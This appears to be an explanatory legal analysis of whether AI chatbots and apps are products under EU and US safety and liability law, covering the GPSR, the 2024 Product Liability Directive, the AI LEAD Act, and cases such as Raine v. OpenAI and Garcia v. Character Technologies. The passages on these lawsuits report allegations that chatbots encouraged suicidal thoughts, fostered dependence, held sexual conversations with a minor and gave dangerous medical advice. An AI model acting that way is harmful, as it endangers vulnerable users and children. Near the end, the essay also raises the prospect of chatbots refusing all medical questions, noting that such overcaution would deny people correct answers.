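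CCIA also argued that the law's drafters had physical goods in mind. It asked whether a software developer would count as a manufacturer and whether software would need packaging and a batch number. The labelling rules show that this worry was reasonable, and the final text further supports CCIA's argument. Article 15 requires companies to identify who supplied any software "embedded into the product", which suggests that software is part of a product and not a product itself. A recital on refunds discusses recalls of the "tangible medium" that carries digital content, such as a DVD. If the content were itself a product, one might expect the recital to discuss recalls of the content too.

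The text also supports the Commission's view. Article 6 uses the word "items" for non-embedded things that change how a product works, which most naturally include apps. If an app is an item in Article 6, it is hard to see why it would not be one in Article 3. Article 9 lets a manufacturer put the identification number somewhere other than on the product when the product's "size or nature" requires it, so the law allows for products that cannot carry a number. Under another recital, the law must also fill gaps for products that "may be developed".

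The legislative history is harder to interpret. Taylor Wessing considers the inclusion of pure software "questionable in view of the legislative process". Lawmakers discussed intangible items and then adopted a definition that does not mention them. They may have decided against covering these items, or they may have thought that "any item" already covered them. A software company could also argue that lawmakers name software when they want to include it, as they did in the New Product Liability Directive.

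The Commission's reading of the law's broad wording is plausible, but the wording doesn't require it. The labelling rules fit software poorly, which is a good reason to amend them but a weaker reason to exempt dangerous apps from the basic safety requirement. That requirement makes as much sense for software as for a ladder. Still, member states can fine companies that break the GPSR, and a company can fairly complain if it has to guess whether the law applies to it.

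The Commission cannot settle the question. Its guidelines state that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and that the Commission might take a different position before the Court. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and one of them could decide that a chatbot is not a product. If an authority acted against an app, the app's maker could challenge the decision in a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Commission also scheduled a "European Product Act" for the third quarter of 2026 in its slides. EU lawmakers could use such a law to add software to the definition of a product or to exclude it.

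### Enforcement so far

European authorities have recalled a product over a software flaw, though the product was a physical device. In early 2019, Iceland issued an alert about the ENOX Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch that let parents track and call the wearer. The watch's app sent data to a server without encryption, and anyone could read or change the data on the server without logging in. A stranger could have located a child or made the watch call a number the stranger chose. The authorities ordered a recall from users. ENOX objected that the watch had passed tests by German regulators the year before.

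The alert treated poor data security as a danger to the wearer, without requiring proof that a stranger had contacted a child. The GPSR's cybersecurity factor now requires similar reasoning. But the alert relied on the Radio Equipment Directive, a specific law for wireless devices, rather than the EU's general safety rules, so it offers little guidance on whether an app without a watch is a product.

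No GPSR action against a standalone app or chatbot appears to have made the news by early December 2026. A minor case may have gone unreported, because national authorities send new alerts to the EU's Safety Gate system every day and journalists cover few of them. The enforcement that has attracted attention concerns physical goods. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in the 2026 "product safety sweep", and that more than four in ten lacked required details. Authorities that find so many problems with listings for physical goods may be in no hurry to test a disputed theory on a large AI company.

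The Commission has acted on ChatGPT, but under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of very large services. These services have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and face additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' well-being. OpenAI has four months to comply.

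According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function, not its conversational one. If a chatbot recommended the grill without searching the web, such a designation would apparently not cover the answer, so the GPSR might still apply. But the DSA regulates services, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission has already classified at least part of ChatGPT as a service. The Commission could answer that the GPSR covers items supplied in the context of a service.

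### The new toy law

EU lawmakers have dealt with mental health more directly for toys. Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, the new Toy Safety Regulation, entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will replace a 2009 directive. Manufacturers will have to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including risks to children's mental health if the toy is digital. Each toy will also need a digital product passport, an electronic record of its compliance that people can open by scanning a code.

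Most of the new rules do not apply until 1 August 2030, but the GPSR can be used in the meantime. According to the Commission's FAQ, it covers some technology-related aspects of toys that the toy legislation does not. Under one of its recitals, manufacturers of connected products likely to affect children should meet "the highest standards of safety, security and privacy by design". An EU authority that found a bear like Kumma on sale would therefore have a legal basis for examining its sexual conversations as a possible risk to a child's mental health, whereas Feldman says the CPSC has no such basis.

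The 2009 directive does not treat computer games as toys, and a general-purpose chatbot on a tablet is not designed for children's play. If a six-year-old has the same conversation on a tablet, an authority that wanted to use product-safety law would probably have to rely on the GPSR and the Commission's disputed reading of "any item".

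## The view that liability after harm should do the governing

A family harmed by a chatbot can sue the developer without waiting for a safety authority to decide whether the chatbot is an "item". Some legislators and lawyers think such lawsuits, and companies' fear of them, should be the main way to keep software safe. A developer could release a product without anyone's approval but would have to pay for the harm the product causes.

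### Why courts might suit software

The argument starts from the developer's knowledge of its own product. The maker of the connected heater, unlike the heater's owners, can test an update before sending it out. Suppose a faulty update would burn ten of the maker's million customers, each burn would cost €50,000, and a €200,000 test would catch the fault. If the maker is strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was careful, it will run the test because skipping it would cost €500,000. No official has to know that such a test exists. Under negligence law, the burned customers would first have to persuade a court that a careful company would have run the test.

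Software also changes too often for advance approval to work easily. A developer may alter a chatbot many times a year, and an agency that had to approve each version would probably delay improvements or stop reviewing versions closely. A court examines one version and one injury, with hindsight. Lawsuits also don't depend on who runs the agency. Families can bring claims over psychological harm even while the CPSC's only commissioner says such harm is outside his remit.

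Lawsuits can uncover evidence that regulators have missed. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued General Motors, and an engineer working for their lawyer took ignition switches apart and found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, had twice decided against investigating the cars. GM began a recall in February 2014 that grew to about 2.6 million vehicles.

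In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell gave the classic account of when liability works better than regulation. He argued that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that it saves money because courts act only when someone is hurt. It works badly when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers do understand their risks better than regulators do. The main weakness of this view is that they may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or their victims may be unlikely to sue.

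### From "all movables" to software

The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985. Council Directive 85/374/EEC defined a product as "all movables" and added electricity, but did not mention software. A program built into a heater was part of the heater, but a downloaded program was harder to classify because many lawyers thought that a movable had to be a physical thing. The European Commission told the European Parliament in 1988 that the directive covered software, but its view did not bind the courts, and the doubt lasted for decades.

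The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the New Product Liability Directive, settles whether software is a product by adding it to the definition. Under the recitals, it makes no difference whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A free product is also covered if a business supplies it. The Directive covers software much more clearly than the GPSR, under which the Commission must rely on the words "any item". But the recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and chatbot companies will argue that this exclusion covers their products' answers.

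The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a heater maker builds a hobbyist's free code into its heaters, the heater maker, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the code.

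The line is less clear when a company gives something away. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant about to release his own app, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a business's website is probably covered because the business context matters more than the price, though he is not quite sure. The same doubt applies to a company that publishes an open-weight model for free and earns money from related services. The recital also describes openly shared source code, and a model's weights are not source code.

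### A claim against a health app

Suppose Katrin, who lives in Leipzig, takes lithium for bipolar disorder. In March 2027 she asks an AI health app whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The app, which an American company launched in January, answers yes. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level, and a week later Katrin is in hospital with lithium poisoning and damaged kidneys.

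She can sue the American company as the manufacturer or, if that is impractical, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If the app runs on another company's model and the fault lies in the model, she can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. Each of them can be liable for the full amount. The app store is liable only if it gave an average consumer the impression that it was the supplier and then failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of her request.

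Katrin must prove her damage without the benefit of a presumption. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of data that she does not use for work. She can therefore claim her medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, and Germany allows it. Under the old rules, as Januschewsky notes, she could not have recovered the first €500 of any property damage, but that threshold no longer applies.

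Next she needs evidence, most of which the company holds. Under Article 9, she must present enough facts to make her claim plausible. A copy of the conversation and her hospital records would probably be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. That could include its test results on drug interactions and its records of similar complaints. The company can ask the court to protect its trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that she and the judge can understand.

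Katrin must also prove that the app was defective, which broadly means less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court will presume a defect in any of four situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Software intended to guide treatment usually needs outside certification under EU medical-device law, so a company that skipped certification could be in trouble here.
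- An obvious malfunction caused the injury. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A fluent, confident and wrong answer is much less obvious, although Katrin's lawyer could argue that approving a well-known dangerous combination comes close.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and Katrin shows that a defect is likely.

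The last of these matters most for AI. Katrin has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the model works. The recitals name machine learning as a kind of complexity that courts should consider. But the directive does not define "likely", so the courts will have to decide how much evidence meets that standard.

Finally, she must show that the defect caused her injury. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is typical of that defect, and lithium poisoning is a typical result of an app missing this interaction. The presumption for excessively difficult cases can also help her establish causation.

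The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might obtain Katrin's records and show that she had taken a double dose of lithium, or that the app had warned her and she ignored the warning. Her own fault can reduce or remove her compensation, but a pharmacist's failure to ask about her other medicines cannot. The company cannot exclude liability by saying in its terms of use that the app does not give medical advice, and a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

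Germany also keeps the development risk defence, under which a company is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Doctors have known for decades that lithium and ibuprofen interact. The company might reply that nobody could have discovered that its model would miss the interaction when a user phrased the question as Katrin did. If courts accepted that reply, the defence could defeat many claims about AI. Courts have good reason to resist it, because the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm.

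Katrin has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the app reached the market, even if she has only just been injured. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

### Where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, since the old one covers only products from before that date. The EU corrected this in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so a user harmed in 2027 by an app from 2025 may still have to argue about whether software is a movable. A large enough update can bring an old product under the new law.

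Most EU countries seem likely to miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, which makes at least four countries by early December. Its parliament passed the law in October, and according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, it is the first full overhaul of German product liability since 1989. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, but Januschewsky found no government bill there on 4 December.

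The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a private person generally cannot enforce it against a company until national law includes it. If Katrin lived in Seville and Spain had still not acted, the court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed. She might be left with a claim against the Spanish state for failing to act, which would be a slow way to get compensation for her damaged kidney.

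Even the countries that act on time will have different rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that Finland's draft leaves out the development risk defence. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, whereas Finland's limits orders to how the company presents the evidence it already has. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to rule on it.

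### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed a companion law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over someone's fault instead of a product's defect. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

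Some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a center-left member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the idea of trying again has divided the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. A Green member told her colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

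Product liability already covers exploding chargers, but the New Product Liability Directive excludes some other harms. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan applicant because of her ethnicity, she suffers discrimination and perhaps a financial loss, but she cannot claim for either under the directive. She would have to use anti-discrimination law or national fault rules, without the directive's help in obtaining evidence.

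### The American bill

The United States has no federal product liability statute for software. On 29 September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to create one for AI, the AI LEAD Act. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and asked why AI should be different. The bill classifies AI systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that point in state after state.

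According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, the bill would let people sue an AI developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect. In some other cases, a jury could infer a defect from the incident itself but would not have to, so the bill helps plaintiffs less than the EU's presumptions do. But it gives more people the right to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General, with a four-year limit on bringing a suit. A business that deploys someone else's AI could be liable if it modified or misused the system without permission.

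The law firm Leake & Andersson also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that occurred before it passed. According to the firm's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, state law would survive except where it conflicts with the bill.

Senators Peter Welch and Angus King cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it in the Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026) shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to revive it with Hawley.

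### The American lawsuits

Plaintiffs have begun suing without waiting for Congress to act. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent. OpenAI denies causing his death. It has argued that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

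In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. To win on these product claims, they must persuade the court that product law applies to ChatGPT, then prove a defect and show that it caused Adam's death. They also claim negligence, which depends on how carefully OpenAI behaved and does not require ChatGPT to be a product. Finally, they claim that OpenAI violated California's law against unfair business practices.

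State governments have focused more on deception. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

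A deception claim depends on the difference between what a company told the public and what was true. It avoids the dispute over whether software is a product, and an attorney general can usually seek penalties without tying the deception to a particular person's injury. But a company can easily protect itself by promising less. A developer that openly described its chatbot as unreliable and unsuitable for children would be harder to sue for deception, even if the chatbot were just as dangerous. Only the product and negligence claims directly pressure a company to change the design.

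### Where lawsuits fall short

Compensation comes too late for the family that brought the charcoal grill indoors. Supporters answer that the threat of a lawsuit works in advance, as it did for the heater maker with its €200,000 test. Europe offers some sign of this. Reed Smith is telling clients to review their software updates, records and insurance before anyone has sued under the new rules. Still, the threat works only if the company expects to pay. If only one in five burned customers sues, skipping the test costs the heater maker €100,000, which is less than the €200,000 it would spend on the test.

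Courts can correct for this with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, and they can hear many small claims together. American law allows both. The EU has rules for collective actions by consumer groups, but punitive damages are rare there.

The directive also relies on regulators more than this view suggests. The simplest way for Katrin to establish a presumption of defect is to show that the company broke a mandatory safety rule, and somebody has to write such rules before the harm occurs. Courts are good at applying these rules to an injury, but they would be slow to work out from scratch how a health app should handle drug interactions.

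Causation is a deeper problem when an AI system makes an existing danger slightly worse. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would have a serious mental-health crisis in a given year anyway, and that using a particular chatbot raises the number to 15. The chatbot then causes a third of the crises among its users. If those 15 users sue separately and each must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their crisis, all of them could lose, because the chance that it did is only one in three. The developer would then pay nothing for the five crises it caused. Some users could still win with individual evidence, such as a record of their conversations. Some courts have also compensated patients for a lost chance of recovery, and judges could extend that idea by making the developer pay each of the 15 users a third of their loss, but this would considerably change the law in most places.

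Many of the strongest cases will settle without a ruling on whether the product was defective. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed to settle with several families, including the plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, whose product claims a federal judge had allowed to go ahead. No jury decided whether the design was defective, so other developers learned that such a chatbot can lead to expensive lawsuits, but not what design would have been acceptable. The Meltons, too, first settled with GM, months before the recall. Supporters can reply that settlements still cost companies money and that pleadings and early rulings remain public. The new Product Liability Directive also requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, which the Commission must collect in a public database. That will help,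 but the database won't cover cases that settle.

Some harms have no suitable plaintiff. The PIRG researchers found a teddy bear that discussed matches and sex, but no injured child who could claim compensation. Some victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. Attorneys general can fill part of this gap, as the suits against OpenAI show, and the AI LEAD Act would also let them bring product claims.

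Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth. A developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still can. This would require a plaintiff with a modest injury from the same kind of failure, and courts would have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that had not happened.

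## The view that a model's output is information, speech or a service

In her claim against the health app, Katrin assumes that a wrong answer can make software defective. The company might reply that its software worked, that only the advice was wrong, and that product law doesn't cover advice. The CPSC's refusal to judge content and the CCIA's objection to treating standalone software as a product both draw on the idea that product law governs objects.

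Lawyers defend AI companies by arguing that words are not products, that words are protected speech, or that software on a company's own servers is a service. If a court decides that a chatbot's answer is not a product, or that the chatbot is a service, an injured user loses strict liability but can still sue for negligence by trying to prove that the company was careless. If the court decides that the answer is protected speech, her negligence claim may fail as well.

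### Words are not products

The leading American case is about a mushroom guide. Two enthusiasts bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and relied on its descriptions when they went picking in 1988. Both became critically ill after eating what they found and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

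The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), ruled for the publisher. It reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. The Restatement's examples of products were all physical things, such as tires and insecticides. The judges accepted that strict liability discourages some inventions, but they thought that losing ideas would be worse. An author who had to pay for readers' injuries even after taking care might decide not to write about cutting trees or keeping bees.

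The mushroom pickers proposed a narrower rule covering only books that teach people how to do something dangerous. The judges thought this limit would be unworkable because a court would have to separate books on how to exercise from books on how to live.

The court also rejected the negligence claim, since a publisher has no general duty to check the facts in its books. That part of the ruling helps a chatbot developer less, because Putnam published other people's text, while a developer's own model generates the answer. The developer resembles the book's authors at least as much as it resembles the publisher, and the mushroom pickers had not sued the authors in this case.

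Several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, although a chart is also information on paper. In one California case, the chart left out the highest land near a landing site. In another, about a crash near Las Vegas, the chart's figures were correct, but two drawings of the same size used scales that differed by a factor of five. The Ninth Circuit distinguished these cases by comparing a chart to a compass, which can be defective because it leads its owner into danger, even if the device itself is physically harmless. The judges considered the mushroom guide more like a book about how to use a compass.

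The court added that "software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also resemble a compass. The case did not involve software, so the remark does not bind later courts. It also does not settle how to classify a chatbot. A forager uses a chatbot as an instrument when she photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, but more like a book when she then asks how experts tell the species apart.

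The EU's highest court faced a similar problem in a case about a newspaper's health advice. On 31 December 2016, a column in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. It mistakenly told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and took it off only when a toxic reaction caused her severe pain.

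In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper that had printed advice about horseradish was not a defective product. Whether a product is defective depends on its own characteristics, including how the maker presents it and how people use it, and the advice did not relate to the newspaper itself. The Court regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The publisher, the printer and the author therefore escaped strict liability, although they could still be liable for fault under national law. The journal article *Product Liability for Information products?* agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's arguments.

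The Court was applying the 1985 directive, which covered movables. The new directive adds software to the definition of a product, but under its recital 13, information is not a product, so strict liability should not extend to the contents of an e-book or media file. Katrin's opponent would say that an answer about lithium and ibuprofen is information, just like the advice about horseradish.

Katrin has a good reply. She claims that the app is a product and that it works badly, not that its answer is a product. Answering questions is the health app's function, whereas a newspaper is the same object whether its advice is right or wrong. The recital's examples are also files whose content somebody fixed in advance. The same recital says that providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, which would achieve little if a chatbot's answers could never show that it was defective. Another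 recital describes the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a service on which the product's functions depend, so the drafters evidently thought that a flow of information could affect a product's safety.

Her reading seems better, but the Court of Justice has not yet considered it, because the new rules are only just beginning to apply.

### Words are protected speech

The US First Amendment restricts government, and a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for speech. Companies have often relied on this to defeat lawsuits that blamed films, music or games for a death. Character.AI made the same argument when Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. In a motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company said that her complaint "squarely alleges that a user was harmed by speech".

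Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, and also to one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He died in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

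In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway accepted part of the free-speech argument. A chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, but the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller who was allowed to challenge a law that discriminated against young male customers.

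However, she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared it to dialogue in video games and posts on social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained why the comparison worked. She doubted that a language model's words necessarily express something, as speech does. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a social media platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

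The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The objection has some merit. If users have a right to receive ideas, it is not obvious why that right should depend on whether a person composed each sentence. If Congress banned chatbots from criticizing the president, most people would rightly see a threat to free speech, even though no human had written the criticism.

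But even if a chatbot's output is speech, its developer could still have to pay for harm it causes. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice for carelessly telling them to take the wrong dose, even though the doctor only spoke. The law also makes people pay for fraud and defamation. A court would have to consider what the speech was and how demanding the liability rule is.

The companies' argument is most persuasive against strict liability. If a developer had to pay for every harmful answer, however careful it had been, its cheapest precaution might be to make its chatbot refuse all medical questions. That would protect users from wrong answers, but people with no doctor to ask would also lose the correct ones.

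### Hosted software is a service

Service providers are usually liable only if they fail to take reasonable care. A client can sue an accountant for careless work, for example, but the concept of a product defect doesn't fit that kind of work. Chatbot companies point out that their users get access to a model, which produces each answer for one person, but never receive a copy of it.

In the EU, the new liability rules largely defeat this argument because they cover cloud software and subscriptions. American law has no equivalent. The latest Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property but allows other things to count if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible property. Courts disagree about what that means for online platforms. In 2023, a California state court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state examined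 social media features one at a time and found some comparable to physical goods.

Conway discussed both decisions and reached a conclusion close to the federal one. She also relied on two Florida cases about apps. In one, someone hit and injured by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the ideas it conveyed. In the other, a magistrate judge recommended allowing product claims against the dating app Grindr over its decisions not to use age detection and to show the nearest users first. The parties ended that case before the trial judge had adopted the recommendation.

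Neither case closely matches a chatbot. A distracting app is dangerous almost regardless of the words on its screen, and users write the messages on Grindr. Character.AI's own software wrote the messages.

Conway divided Garcia's complaint. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app", such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Those mannerisms included the three dots that show someone is typing and hesitations such as "Uhm", so her design category included some of the characters' words.

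The reasons for strict liability fit hosted software fairly well. A developer can test one model and spread the cost over millions of users, whereas an accountant works for a limited number of clients. Strict liability can also apply when the customer doesn't own the product, as Florida's Supreme Court held for companies that rent out defective goods. Developers' best reply is that a rented object is the same for everyone who rents it, while a chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user types.

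### What *Garcia* settled

The ruling allowed Garcia to pursue product liability, negligence and deceptive-practices claims, among others. It also let her argue that Google had supplied a defective component, because she alleged that Google contributed technology to the model and helped build it into the app. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

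The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, said in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the ruling had reached the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product. That goes somewhat further than the order, which called the app a product for some purposes. But the reading had a basis in the part about Google, where Conway accepted for the time being that a model's human-like character could be the defect.

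The law professor Eric Goldman was more skeptical. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he predicted that the decision would lead to more lawsuits and suggested that early victories like this one might offer "false hope". No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI failed to get permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

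After the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). *Garcia* is a trial judge's preliminary opinion, so other courts can follow it if they find it convincing, but they don't have to.

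### The cases of 2026

Two 2026 decisions involving OpenAI leave open whether ChatGPT is a product. On 3 February Judge Stephen Murphy signed the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with other lawsuits under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The National Law Review counts twelve of them. The name reflects what the plaintiffs allege. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge so that several courts don't repeat the same work.

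In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he ruled on procedural grounds, finding that a related case in state court would not resolve all the claims.

Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a legal advice article for AI companies, observed after the Garcia settlement that courts had not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for chatbots. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. It made these arguments when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according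 to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

This version of the information argument differs from Putnam's because the facts at issue were presumably true. A true statement about firearms is not defective in the way that a wrong description of a mushroom is, so the plaintiffs need to show a different fault, such as a failure to recognize that a user was planning an attack. One plaintiff, a widow, argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

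In May, Google also argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability, in a lawsuit by a father whose son died by suicide, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Nobody can inspect a chatbot's future answers the way an editor can read a column before publication, but that also gives courts a reason to examine the chatbot's design. If a company cannot check each answer before a user sees it, it can prevent harm mainly through its decisions about training, filters and access.

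### A missing age check

Conway's distinction is easiest to apply when a plaintiff can describe the fault without quoting the conversation. If an app lets a 12-year-old into a service for adults, the fault exists before the child types anything, and the company can correct it without changing any answer to adults. A claim about this fault concerns the app's design, and the court in *Garcia* treated it that way.

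Even so, the danger of omitting an age check depends partly on what a child will find in the app. An app that only teaches multiplication doesn't need one. Age limits can also restrict speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify ages. A claim that an app should have kept children away from sexual role-play is therefore stronger than a claim that it should have kept teenagers away from chatbots altogether.

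### A false medical dose

If a father asks a general-purpose chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give his one-year-old, and it answers 15 millilitres when the correct amount is 5, the error looks like one of content because it is a wrong number in a sentence. A Florida pastor has brought a roughly similar lawsuit, alleging that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

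The father's lawyer could argue that the same error is a design fault because the developer should have made the chatbot look up doses in a medical database. The companies have a serious objection, because a lawyer can describe almost any bad sentence as a missing safeguard. Conway wrote that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects, and one could say the same of the wrong dose. If that is enough for a design claim, her exclusion for ideas and expressions covers almost nothing.

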